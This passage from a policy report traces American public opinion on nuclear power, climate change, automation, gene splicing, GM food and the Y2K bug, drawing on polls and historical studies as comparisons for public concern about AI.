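Confidence in nuclear safety seems to have fallen further before the next major accident. *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (Bisconti, 2021) reports that in 1984, 46 percent of Americans rated the safety of nuclear plants low and 35 percent rated it high. Harris asked a different question in 1979, so the comparison is rough. If the decline was real, the cancelled plants and the freeze campaign may both have contributed.

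On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. It had no containment building to hold in the radiation. Walker puts the release of iodine-131, which can cause thyroid cancer, at about 7 million curies, compared with fewer than 20 at Three Mile Island. The design of American commercial reactors ruled out the same runaway reaction, but 55 percent of Americans in a CBS News poll thought an equally severe accident was likely in the United States.

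By June, 73 percent told Gallup they opposed a nuclear plant in their area, up from 60 percent in 1979. An ABC News–Washington Post poll in May found 78 percent against building more plants anywhere in the country. But respondents to the same poll opposed closing existing plants, 54 to 41 percent.

In Rosa's account, Three Mile Island left the public ambivalent about nuclear power, and Chernobyl turned that ambivalence into firm opposition. In March 1999, nearly 13 years after Chernobyl, 60 percent still opposed building more plants and 26 percent were in favour. Large majorities also expected nuclear power to be an important source of electricity in the future, which Rosa reads as a wish to keep the option open.

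The protest movement did not last as long as public opposition to new plants. At least 65,000 people attended a rally in Washington in May 1979. When the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in October 1985, about 50 demonstrators came. Opposition may have lasted longer because few Americans had to choose between accepting a new reactor and going short of electricity, as utilities did not want to build any.

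### Fukushima and the recovery

Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* tracks answers to a milder question, whether people favour using nuclear energy as a source of electricity. The table also draws on Gallup (2015) and an earlier Gallup release.

| Year | Favour using nuclear energy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| 1994 | 57 |
| 2001 | 46 |
| 2010 | 62 |
| 2011 | 57 |
| 2012 | 57 |
| 2015 | 51 |
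| 2016 | 44 |
| 2023 | 55 |
| 2025 | 61 |

The disaster at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan happened shortly after Gallup's 2011 poll. A year later, support for nuclear power was the same, so any drop the accident caused had not lasted. Support fell later, and by 2016 a majority was opposed for the only time in the series. Gallup suggests that cheap oil and gas had made nuclear power seem less necessary.

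Support has since recovered on several survey questions. Pew Research Center found that the share who favour more nuclear plants rose from 43 percent in 2020 to 59 percent in 2025. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that a record 46 percent wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power in March 2026, up from 39 percent in 2021. Bisconti Research (2026), which specialises in nuclear energy, reports 77 percent in favour and 23 percent opposed. Those figures leave nobody undecided, which helps explain why support is so high.

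To explain the rise in support for nuclear power, Gallup points to inflation and to technology companies' need for electricity to run AI data centres. Energy needs probably matter, but personal worry about energy doesn't explain the timing well. As support rose, the share of Americans who worried a great deal about the price and availability of energy fell from 47 percent in 2022 to 35 percent in 2025. Climate change is another reason. When Pew asked supporters to explain their view in their own words, 40 percent said nuclear power was clean or low in carbon.

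Politicians have also changed their public positions on nuclear power. Members of Congress from both parties back expanding it, and President Trump has issued four executive orders to promote it. Republicans have long favoured nuclear power more than Democrats have, and their support rose by 12 points in Gallup's polls between 2023 and 2025. But the Pew Research Center found that support had grown by about 15 points in each party since 2020, so Republicans following Trump doesn't fully explain the rise. Pew's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) found that 54 percent of Republicans want the government to encourage nuclear power, compared with 38 percent of Democrats.

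Fear of accidents has weakened too. Bisconti found that by 2021, 57 percent gave nuclear plants high safety ratings and only 19 percent gave low ones. But ecoAmerica's *American Climate Perspectives Survey 2025, Vol. V* (2025) reports that majorities still have concerns about health, safety and waste. Some people with these concerns must also support nuclear power, since more than half the country does.

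Nuclear power is still less popular when the plant would be nearby. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 53 percent opposed a plant in their area and 45 percent were in favour, compared with 63 percent opposed and 34 percent in favour in 2001. Technology companies hope to reopen closed plants to power AI data centres, including the Three Mile Island reactor that was not damaged in the accident and shut in 2019. Finding sites for the data centres may be harder than finding sites for reactors, since seven in ten Americans told Gallup they would oppose a data centre in their area.

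## The environment and climate change

Anthony Downs built his model of the issue-attention cycle around the environment, so it can be tested against more than 50 years of later polls on that issue. The environmental movement later took up climate change, and the history of that issue shows what can happen to public concern when the two parties take opposite sides.

### Earth Day and the laws that followed

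In 1965, Gallup gave people a list of ten national problems and asked which three the government should concentrate on. Only 17 percent chose reducing air and water pollution, which ranked ninth, just behind highway safety. When Gallup asked again in late April 1970, 53 percent chose it, and it ranked second, three points behind crime. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern*, a late-1970s review of polls, reports that many other surveys confirmed the rise. Because people could choose only three problems, the rise shows that pollution had gained priority over other problems, which AI has not yet done.

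The 1970 poll took place just after the first Earth Day on April 22, when Americans held rallies and teach-ins across the country. Hardly any environmental movement had existed before then. According to *The Prehistory of Earth Day*, the old conservation groups protected wildlife and wilderness, while single-issue groups such as Stamp Out Smog in Los Angeles fought air pollution. The Environmental Defense Fund was essentially a handful of lawyers and scientists who brought high-profile lawsuits. Gallup (2000) describes how Earth Day combined the activism of the 1960s with concern about pollution, and activists founded new groups such as the Natural Resources Defense Council.

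Congress and President Nixon, a Republican, acted almost at once. Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1970, and the Senate passed that year's Clean Air Act with no votes against it. Congress passed the Clean Water Act in 1972, over Nixon's veto, and the Endangered Species Act in 1973. The Mackinac Center's *Earth Day Thirty Years Later* notes that environmentalists achieved their main legal goals before many of their organisations existed, while the civil rights movement worked for decades to win its main laws.

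### Testing Downs's forecast

By 1972, Downs expected public interest in the environment to decline, though the conservative blog Power Line notes that he thought this cycle would last longer than most. Pollution did not fit well with his condition for such a cycle that the problem mainly hurts a minority, because smog reaches nearly everyone in a city.

The environment did fall quickly as a public priority. The pollster Louis Harris asked people to name the two or three biggest problems they wanted the next president or Congress to deal with, and mentions of pollution dropped sharply after 1970. By 1977, people mostly named the cost of living and unemployment. Resources for the Future attributes the drop to competition from other issues and to news coverage, which had given the environment little prominence since 1972 apart from the occasional oil spill.

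Concern rose over some of the same years. Between 1973 and 1976, the share of people who told Harris that air pollution was a "very serious" problem rose from 34 to 66 percent, and the share for water pollution from 40 to 67 percent. Almost six in ten also thought the country was making progress against pollution, so their concern wasn't simply a reaction to inaction. In 1977, after several years of rapidly growing spending, 47 percent still thought the government spent too little on the environment, and 11 percent thought it spent too much.

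Downs expected interest to fade as people realised what they would have to give up for a solution, and polls from 1977 give him some support. In one, 55 percent agreed that environmental standards "cannot be too high" and that improvements must continue regardless of cost. But when the same pollster described companies cutting production and jobs to reduce pollution, 42 percent put production and jobs first, 29 percent put pollution first and 18 percent said both mattered. Americans also narrowly accepted weaker air pollution laws if that would increase coal production.

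*Environmental problems and protection* (Dunlap and Scarce 1991) found that public support for protecting the environment had persisted and had risen substantially in the years before 1991. When Gallup asked people to choose between protecting the environment and economic growth, 61 percent chose the environment in 1984, 71 percent in 1990 and 67 percent in 2000. But the environment remained a low priority. In a January 1996 poll described in *Resources*, 12 percent named air and water pollution among the things that concerned them most, about the same as throughout the 1990s.

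Downs was therefore right about priority and news coverage, and that the new institutions would last, but he would have been wrong to expect people to stop caring. People kept caring partly because the groups and agencies of the 1970s had staff whose job was to keep working on pollution after reporters stopped covering it. *US environmental policy and politics from the 1960s to the 1990s* describes how groups such as the Sierra Club greatly increased their political influence over 30 years, though they still had less money than business groups.

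These groups could also win new support when environmental policy came under attack. In *The State of Environmentalism in the U.S.*, Dunlap (2007) recalls that they stirred up a widespread public backlash in the early 1980s, when they thought the Reagan administration was trying to weaken environmental protection. They could not repeat this under George W. Bush, but they had not collapsed. In March 2007, 43 percent of Americans said they had given money to an environmental or wildlife group in the past year, and 19 percent said they had been active in one. People probably overstate their involvement to pollsters, but the figures were slightly higher than in 2000.

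Sympathy for the environmental movement fell more than activity in it did. Dunlap (2010) reports in *At 40, Environmental Movement Endures, With Less Consensus* that the share of Americans who thought the movement had done more good than harm dropped from 75 percent in 2000 to 62 percent in 2010. The share fell by 5 points among Democrats and by 21 among Republicans. In 1970, differences between the parties on environmental questions were often not statistically significant.

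### Worry about climate change since 1989

Gallup has asked Americans since 1989 how much they personally worry about global warming. The table gives selected years as percentages, with the 2026 figures from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| Year | Worry a great deal | Do not worry at all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1989 | 35 | 12 |
| 1997 | 24 | 17 |
| 2000 | 40 | 12 |
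| 2004 | 26 | 19 |
| 2007 | 41 | 16 |
| 2008 | 37 | 17 |
| 2009 | 34 | 20 |
| 2010 | 28 | 29 |
| 2011 | 25 | 28 |
| 2014 | 34 | 24 |
| 2016 | 37 | 19 |
| 2017 | 45 | 16 |
| 2020 | 46 | 19 |
| 2026 | 44 | 23 |

Worry about climate change rose and fell several times rather than going through one cycle. The steepest sustained fall was between 2007 and 2011, when strong worry dropped by 16 points. Strong worry passed its 2007 level in 2017 and has stayed near 40 percent or above since, so the earlier decline was not the lasting loss of interest that it could reasonably have seemed in 2011.

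Small changes in the series mean little. Gallup changed the wording twice, from the "greenhouse effect" or global warming to global warming alone, and later to global warming or climate change. The time of year may also affect the results. In 1999 Gallup asked the question in both March and April, and strong worry was 6 points higher in April, the month of Earth Day. Gallup also conducted the 2000 poll in April, which may partly explain that year's high figure.

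The share of people who worried a great deal was similar in 2000 and 2026, at 40 and 44 percent, but opinion became more polarized. The share who gave one of the two middle answers, a fair amount or only a little, fell from 47 to 34 percent, and the share who did not worry at all almost doubled.

Most of the change followed party lines. Gallup also asks when the effects of global warming will begin. These are the percentages who say the effects have already begun, from *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) and Gallup's later polls.

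| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | 48 | 52 | 4 |
| 2001 | 49 | 61 | 12 |
| 2006 | 45 | 70 | 25 |
| 2008 | 42 | 76 | 34 |
| 2010 | 29 | 70 | 41 |
| 2016 | 41 | 75 | 34 |
| 2021 | 29 | 82 | 53 |
| 2026 | 28 | 82 | 54 |

Democrats and Republicans began with almost the same level of worry, much closer than they were on the pace of AI development in September 2026. They then moved apart for most of three decades. The recovery in worry after 2016 came entirely from Democrats and independents. The share of Democrats who worry a great deal averaged 49 percent from 2009 to 2016 and has averaged 69 percent since, while the average for independents rose from 29 to 45 percent. The Republican average fell from 15 to 11 percent, and the share in 2026 was a record low of 6 percent.

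### How the parties divided

Republican leaders did not always oppose action on climate change. AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* notes that the first President Bush supported the 1992 United Nations climate convention, which the Senate considered so popular that it held no roll-call vote. It argues that Republicans turned against environmentalism only after 1990. That oversimplifies the history of the party's leaders, given the fights of the early Reagan years, but it fits the polls. Dunlap found that partisan differences became more noticeable in the mid-1990s, particularly among members of Congress but also among voters.

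The theory of elite cues predicts that people will divide once they learn where their leaders stand. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, tested this with Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010. Party predicted environmental concern more strongly each decade, and the split was especially clear on global warming. People seemed to sort themselves by party only as they gained information and became familiar with what elites were saying. Learning more about an issue can therefore increase disagreement if much of what people learn is which side their party is on.

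The partisan gap on whether warming had begun grew by 21 points between 1997 and March 2006, and by another 9 points by March 2008. Some people blame Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, who released his documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* in May 2006. Breakthrough Institute's *How “An Inconvenient Truth” Contributed to Partisan Polarization on Climate* (2014) argues that the film made the subject more partisan, and notes that Gallup and Pew both found the gap growing in the two years after its release. But most of the growth came before the film, so Gore can at most have sped up a division that was well under way.

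### What moved opinion between 2002 and 2010

Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) made the most thorough attempt to explain the rise and fall of concern in these years, in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*. Because no pollster had asked the same question often enough, they combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index covering 2002 to 2010. The surveys came from six polling organisations and included 14 different questions and 84,086 respondents.

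They used a method devised by the political scientist James Stimson, which relies on changes in the answers to each question rather than on their level. Suppose the share of people calling warming a serious problem rises from 40 to 44 percent in one pollster's surveys, and the share calling it a threat rises from 60 to 66 percent in another's. Both shares have risen by a tenth, so the index also rises by a tenth.

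The index stayed between about 41 and 45 until the end of 2005, climbed to about 53 by the third quarter of 2007, and fell below 45 by the end of 2008. Brulle and his colleagues tested five possible causes: extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, the work of advocacy groups, and cues from political elites. They measured elite cues by counting congressional press releases, hearings and votes on climate change. They also accounted for economic output, unemployment, war deaths and oil prices.

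Elite cues and the economy had the largest effects on public concern about climate change. Media coverage also mattered, but it largely reflected what politicians were saying and how the economy was doing. Extreme weather had no effect, and scientific information had very little. Brulle and Jenkins (2012), in *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, add that most advocacy made little difference. Gore's film, the exception, raised concern strongly but briefly.

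An Ohio State University release, *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are* (2012), links changes in the index to political and economic events. Concern rose in 2006 and 2007, when Republican senators such as John McCain were working with Democrats on climate bills and the economy was growing. It fell as Republicans in Congress voted against environmental measures more often and the economy shrank. "The politics overwhelms the science," Jenkins said. The best evidence that politics had an effect apart from the economy is that concern rose briefly in the second quarter of 2009, when unemployment was high but Democrats were issuing a stream of statements in favour of a climate bill.

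These conclusions are less certain than they sound. The study covers nine years, or 36 quarters, which is not much data for separating so many causes. When the researchers added the previous quarter's index to their model, to allow for concern that carries over, none of the other factors was statistically significant. They left that term out of their published results, citing statistical research which warns that it can hide real effects in data like theirs. That choice is defensible, but the main result depends on it. Influence could also run the other way, since politicians may speak up about climate change when they see that voters care.

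Gallup's polls suggest that the weather may affect worry about global warming. In 2012, 2016 and 2017, large majorities of Americans reported an unusually warm winter, and each time the share who were strongly worried was at least 5 points higher than the year before. Three winters are too few to establish a link, and the 2017 increase may partly reflect Donald Trump having just taken office. All three winters came after the period Brulle and his colleagues studied, so the polls do not directly contradict their finding about weather.

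### The finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber offered another explanation for such declines. Under her "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people can worry only so much, so when one worry grows, others shrink. Hilgartner and Bosk described a similar limit on attention in newspapers and Congress, while Weber's applies to each person's worry.

Local News Matters' *Does climate change concern drop during a global pandemic* (2021) traces the hypothesis to studies done after the 2008 financial collapse, which found people more likely to doubt that climate change was real or severe. The timing and the effect of the economy in the Brulle study both fit the hypothesis, but the recession coincided with a partisan fight over a climate bill. Between 2008 and 2010, the share who thought warming had begun fell by 13 points among Republicans and by 6 among Democrats. Unemployment worried people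 in both parties, so a limit on worry does not explain why one party changed about twice as much as the other. People may also have feared that climate policy would eliminate jobs, which would give them a reason to resist it even if they could still worry about the climate.

The Covid pandemic gave researchers a better test, because it created a huge new worry while Congress was not considering a climate bill. Two small early studies, in Britain and the United States, found no drop in concern about climate change. A larger British study, which compared surveys taken 14 months apart, also found none. Gallup found that 46 percent of Americans were strongly worried in early March 2020, when the pandemic had barely reached most of them, and 43 percent were a year later, a difference within the margin of error.

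Some evidence supports the hypothesis. WRVO's *Study finds COVID-19 distracted people, forcing climate change to the back burner* (2022) describes a study, led by the political scientist Oleg Smirnov, of Twitter posts. Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022) quotes its abstract, which reports that as Covid cases and deaths rose, posts about climate change became less negative and expressed less fear and anger. But the tone of posts measures worry only indirectly. It could change because frightened people had switched to posting about the virus, even if they were still as worried about the climate.

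*Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* helps reconcile these results by measuring attention and worry separately in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to Covid and worried about it more, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. This suggests that attention is limited in a way that worry is not, which would also explain why pollution could disappear from lists of the country's biggest problems in the 1970s while more people than ever called it very serious.

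### What party sorting gained and cost

Party sorting has probably helped keep climate change in politics. Once a party adopts an issue, its candidates, donors and activists have a reason to raise it whatever is in the news. The party's voters also respond when the other side takes power. Yi and Brenan (2025) found in *More Americans Think U.S. Doing Too Little on Environment* that the share of Americans who thought the country was doing too little for the environment rose from 50 to 57 percent in the year Trump returned to office. Among Democrats, it reached a record 91 percent.

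In June 2009 the House voted 219 to 212 for a bill to limit greenhouse gas emissions (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2019), but the Senate never voted on it. Dunlap and colleagues consider the growing split between the parties one critical cause of the bill's failure, because it left few Republicans willing to support any compromise. They list many other reasons: President Obama was slow to make it a priority, environmental groups relied on corporate partners rather than local supporters, the recession pushed the issue aside, and fossil fuel companies and conservative groups campaigned hard against the bill.

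Democrats eventually passed large subsidies for clean energy in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, using budget reconciliation and no Republican votes. Three years later, Republicans used the same procedure to end or cut back many of them in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that Trump's second administration has quickly reversed older climate policies too. In the March 2026 Pew survey it describes, 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more. The gap has never been below 51 points in the decade that Pew has asked the question.

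The laws of the early 1970s have lasted much better. The Clean Air Act is still in force, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that it covers greenhouse gases. When Congress would not pass a climate law, Obama used the 1970 act to write limits for power plants. Trump's first administration repealed those limits but could not repeal the act.

An issue can survive without a party championing it. Concern about pollution lasted through the 1970s and 1980s, when the parties differed far less, because environmental laws, agencies and groups already existed. Climate change had no comparable federal law before the parties divided, so supporters of climate action depended more on winning elections. They have also struggled to make the issue a priority for the public. Many Americans worry a great deal about climate change, but hardly anyone names the environment when Gallup asks for the country's most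 important problem.

Republicans still worry about some environmental problems. In the same March survey, 38 percent of them worried a great deal about pollution of drinking water, compared with 6 percent about climate change (UPI, 2026). Among all adults, 46 percent worried a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centres, about the same share as for climate change.

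## Automation, gene splicing and the year 2000 bug

Concern about climate change has lasted for decades, but some fears about technology fade within a few years. Worry about automation subsided in the mid-1960s as unemployment fell. Concern about gene splicing eased in the late 1970s after many of the scientists who had raised the alarm changed their minds. The year 2000 computer bug had a deadline, which passed without major trouble, and people still disagree about whether the repairs were the reason.

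### Automation and the "Triple Revolution"

In March 1964, a group of writers, economists and activists sent President Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". The signatories included the civil rights leader Bayard Rustin and the writer Michael Harrington, according to Dissent's *The Triple Revolution*. They described upheavals in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", their word for combining computers with machines that regulate themselves. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) warned of "unprecedented economic and social disorder" if the country did not adapt. It expected machines to produce more and more with fewer workers, so people could no longer rely on jobs for income. It wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income "as a matter of right". The conservative journal Modern Age quoted that demand in order to attack it.

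*Newsweek* ran a cover story on automation in January 1965, and *Confronting Automation*, by the historian Andrew Meade McGee, describes a growing "automation panic" among journalists and the public. But few workers seem to have feared for their own jobs. Marist Poll's *Time Machine* cites a 1965 Harris poll in which 8 percent said they felt threatened by automation at work, while more than three in four said it would make no difference. They may still have worried about other people's jobs, as many Americans do now because of AI.

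Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964, when unemployment was about 5 percent. The 14 members who signed its report included the auto workers' union head Walter Reuther, the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell and Thomas Watson of IBM. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them.

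Bell attacked the memorandum in The New York Review of Books while the commission was still at work. He objected that its argument rested on striking examples rather than figures for the whole economy. The federal government had automated its offices as much as any industry, yet a survey of 1,325,000 employees in ten agencies found that computers had displaced only 1,628 of them in three years. Most of those displaced moved to other jobs at the same level, and no more than 2 percent, about 33 people, lost their jobs. Bell acknowledged that the government could absorb these workers because it was growing.

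*Technology and the American Economy* (National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, 1966) extended this argument to the country as a whole. If output per hour rises by 3 percent in a year, the labour force grows by 1.5 percent, and average working hours fall by 0.5 percent, the economy must grow by about 4 percent to keep the unemployment rate steady. With slower growth, unemployment rises even if the pace of invention has not changed.

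The commission found that this had happened in the 1950s. Output grew by 2.4 percent a year between 1953 and 1960, and another 0.4 points a year would have kept unemployment from rising. After 1960, growth averaged just over 4.5 percent, and unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965. Companies kept installing machines throughout those years, so the fall is strong evidence against the memorandum's account of unemployment.

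The commissioners found that technology was changing faster. Output per hour had risen by 2 percent a year before 1947 and 3.2 percent since. But much of the acceleration came from farming. Outside farming, the rate rose only from 2 to 2.5 percent. They concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". They saw no sharp break with the past and expected none in the next decade, the only period Congress had asked them to consider.

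Ben Seligman, an economist who had signed the memorandum, was not reassured. He pointed out in *Automation and the State*, published in Commentary, that output had recently grown by as much as 6 percent a year without creating jobs for the people who most needed them, such as displaced and unskilled workers. The commission partly agreed. It held that weak demand determined how many people were out of work, but that technology helped determine which people and towns suffered. Coal mining had lost 46 percent of its jobs in seven years, and Appalachia had not recovered.

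The commissioners therefore recommended that the government act as an employer of last resort and guarantee families a minimum income. They had rejected the memorandum's forecast but accepted a milder version of its remedy. Congress did not adopt either proposal in full. The House passed a guaranteed family income in 1970, but the Senate did not.

By the time the commission reported in February 1966, unemployment had fallen to 3.8 percent, according to Conversable Economist (2014). The commission's chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote that concern had turned to inflation as the war in Vietnam intensified. In the *Detroit Free Press*, Robinson (1965) was already mocking predictions that automation would push unemployment to 10 percent that year. Downs's cycle fits this case poorly because the public never had to face the cost of a solution. Instead, an improving economy made the problem seem less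 urgent, and Vietnam displaced it in the news, as it did nuclear weapons.

The worry has returned several times. GovAI's *Trend across time* notes that government agencies, think tanks and news organisations began polling on technological unemployment in the 1980s, when unemployment was relatively high. But the worry can also be widespread when unemployment is low. In 2017, with the unemployment rate close to 4 percent, 72 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they were worried about a future in which machines could do many human jobs, and only 33 percent were enthusiastic, according to Benton's *Automation in Everyday Life*. The widespread worry about AI and jobs in 2026 has also come without mass unemployment, so a strong economy may not end it as quickly as one did in 1966.

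### Recombinant DNA and the scientists' moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA or gene splicing. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

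In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments until they understood the dangers better. As far as anyone knows, every researcher complied. The AI laboratories ignored a similar request in 2023, but the biologists had the advantage that few laboratories could do the work, governments paid for most of it, and several signers would have to stop their own experiments.

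About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to proceed with gene-splicing research. They agreed that most of the research could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets and controlled airflow. Others were biological and required bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants also agreed that some experiments were too dangerous to do for the time being.

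Some critics objected that scientists had made these decisions. *Germ Line Gene Editing* quotes Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists "were making public policy" and doing so in private. His bill to set up a commission on such research passed the Senate in May 1976 but died in the House.

On June 23, 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines based on the Asilomar approach. The guidelines covered only research with federal support, so private companies could legally ignore them.

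### The fight in Cambridge

On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a special laboratory for gene splicing. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had called the hearing, told the scientists to avoid abbreviations because most people in the room were laypeople. "We don't understand your alphabet," he said, according to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*. Time's *Doomsday* quoted his fear that "something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein".

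Some opponents were scientists. In *Recombinant DNA Research* (1976), the Boston chapter of the left-wing group Science for the People warned of "potentially disastrous effects" on the health of people living nearby. In July the council imposed a three-month moratorium. It later extended the moratorium, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

Meanwhile, a board of citizens studied the evidence and recommended letting the work go ahead under extra safeguards. In February 1977 the council adopted the board's rules, which *Time* described as only slightly stricter than the federal ones. Vellucci proposed a complete ban and lost. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that he then voted for the ordinance, making the vote unanimous.

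The ordinance was the first local law on genetic experiments in the country, and Cambridge later became a world centre of biotechnology. Cambridge Day credits the debate with leading to the boom. Clear rules may well have reassured companies and residents, but the industry would probably have come anyway because Harvard and MIT are both in the city. The regulation at least did not stop the industry from growing there.

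### Why Congress did not pass a law

Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near-consensus that Congress would regulate gene-splicing research, and treated the scope and strictness of the law as the main open questions. Members of Congress eventually introduced 16 bills, but none became law.

The main reason is that the scientists who had warned the public were no longer so worried. Experiments had shown that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut and was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reports that by April 1977, Berg and others behind the guidelines had concluded that they had greatly overstated the danger. That June, 137 participants in a scientific conference signed a letter to Congress opposing a strict bill from Kennedy. Walter Sullivan found it ironic that the bill was advancing just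 as some of the first people to warn of the danger had decided the work was safe and were lobbying against the bill's toughest provisions.

Scientists also had a professional interest in avoiding regulation, which is some reason to distrust their change of mind. But the same people had postponed their own experiments in 1974, against their own interest, and by 1977 they had evidence that other scientists could check.

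Congress was also divided over preemption, as it is now over AI. After the trouble in Cambridge, Harvard lobbied for a federal law that would override local rules. Critics replied that towns should be able to protect their own residents. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* described the House bill of June 1978 as a compromise on this question. As members argued, researchers did more experiments and no one fell ill, so the bills came to seem less urgent.

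The alarm over gene splicing nevertheless led to lasting rules. The NIH relaxed its guidelines as evidence accumulated but never abolished them, and research institutions that receive its money for this work must still have committees to review it. Companies mostly followed the rules voluntarily. The NIH could act without new legislation because it already controlled much of the research funding, whereas private companies pay for most of the development of frontier AI.

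### Genetically modified food

Gene splicing became controversial again when it was used in food. American shops began selling a genetically modified tomato in 1994, and modified maize and soya soon became common ingredients. Scientific reviews have found no evidence that the approved foods are less safe to eat than others, but many Americans remain uneasy. The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that genetically modified food was worse for health than other food rose from 39 percent in 2016 to 49 percent in 2018.

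This unease has rarely been a priority. In 2013, researchers at Rutgers University asked Americans what extra information they would like on food labels, and only 7 percent brought up genetic modification. When the researchers asked directly whether companies should have to label modified food, 73 percent said yes. Polls on AI show the same gap between the concerns people raise themselves and those they express when asked.

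Campaigners for labels tried to turn this broad, shallow support into law. Early polls suggested that a 2012 ballot measure in California would pass easily. The measure lost 51 to 49 percent after food and seed companies spent about $46 million against it, warning of higher grocery bills. Voters in Washington State rejected a similar measure the next year.

Vermont's legislature then passed a labelling law in 2014. National brands would have to change their packaging everywhere or make special labels for one small state, so companies that had fought compulsory labels began to want a national standard. In July 2016 Congress passed a law that overrode Vermont's and let companies put the information behind a code that shoppers scan with a phone. Campaigners had won a national disclosure rule on an issue few voters ranked highly, but its terms were much closer to what the industry wanted.

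### The year 2000 bug

To save memory, early programmers often stored years as two digits, so 1998 became 98. In 2000, a computer might therefore read 00 as 1900 and miscalculate a pension or reject a valid credit card. By the late 1990s, many people feared that the bug, known as Y2K, would also affect the chips inside lifts, power stations and aircraft systems, and that one failure would cause others.

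President Clinton set up a council to coordinate repairs in February 1998, and the Senate formed a special committee that April. Gallup then polled the public through the final year. The table gives percentages of adults.

| Date of poll | Had heard a great deal about Y2K | Expected major problems | Very or somewhat concerned | Had stockpiled food and water or planned to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
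| December 1998 | 39 | 34 | 56 | 26 |
| March 1999 | 56 | 21 | – | 39 |
| August 1999 | 64 | 11 | 36 | 36 |
| November 1999 | 70 | 12 | – | 40 |
| December 1999 | 67 | 7 | 29 | 42 |

Americans became much less worried about Y2K as they heard more about it, probably because much of the news in 1999 was about banks and agencies finishing their repairs. Stockpiling was a poor sign of how frightened people were, since more people planned to store food and water even as their fear fell. A few extra tins cost little and would get eaten anyway, which may explain the increase.

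In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem estimated that American spending on the problem was about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. Congress also passed two laws, one to encourage companies to share information about their repairs and the other to discourage frivolous lawsuits. The new year brought hundreds of reported glitches, such as late Medicare payments, double-billed credit cards and trouble with a spy satellite, but no serious disruption. The committee disbanded on February 29, 2000.

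### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) argued that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and the country repaired only its critical systems, yet it had no more trouble than the United States. Many small businesses and schools had done little and were also fine. Quiggin thought most organisations should have waited and fixed whatever broke, apart from the few systems that could not safely stop. Before the new year, the President's council found that over 70 percent of companies had already had Y2K glitches, and the public had noticed almost none of them.

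Quiggin blamed lopsided incentives rather than a conspiracy by consultants. Managers who advised waiting would get little credit for saving money but a lot of blame if a system failed. Ordering a full repair was safe either way, because a quiet new year would seem to prove that the repairs had worked. Company boards that feared lawsuits might well have wasted their own money too, contrary to the argument of Stephen Horn, the congressman quoted in Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000), that the spending must have been necessary because boards would not do so.

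Defenders of the repairs reply that countries that did little benefited from the work of those that did a lot. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out that software companies sent corrected programs all over the world. The Senate committee added that latecomers used American tools and experience, and that some temporarily turned their computers' clocks back. Quiggin asked why, if borrowing worked so well, Australia should not have done the same as Italy. But not every country could have borrowed, because someone had to write the corrections first.

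The fears about chips now look the least justified. Forecasters had expected 2 to 3 percent of them to fail, but tests in late 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001 percent. The problem in older financial software was real, and repairs there probably prevented a good deal of trouble. Nobody can say how much, since no government evaluated the work properly afterwards. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* notes that even the Senate committee avoided looking closely at whether the money was well spent.

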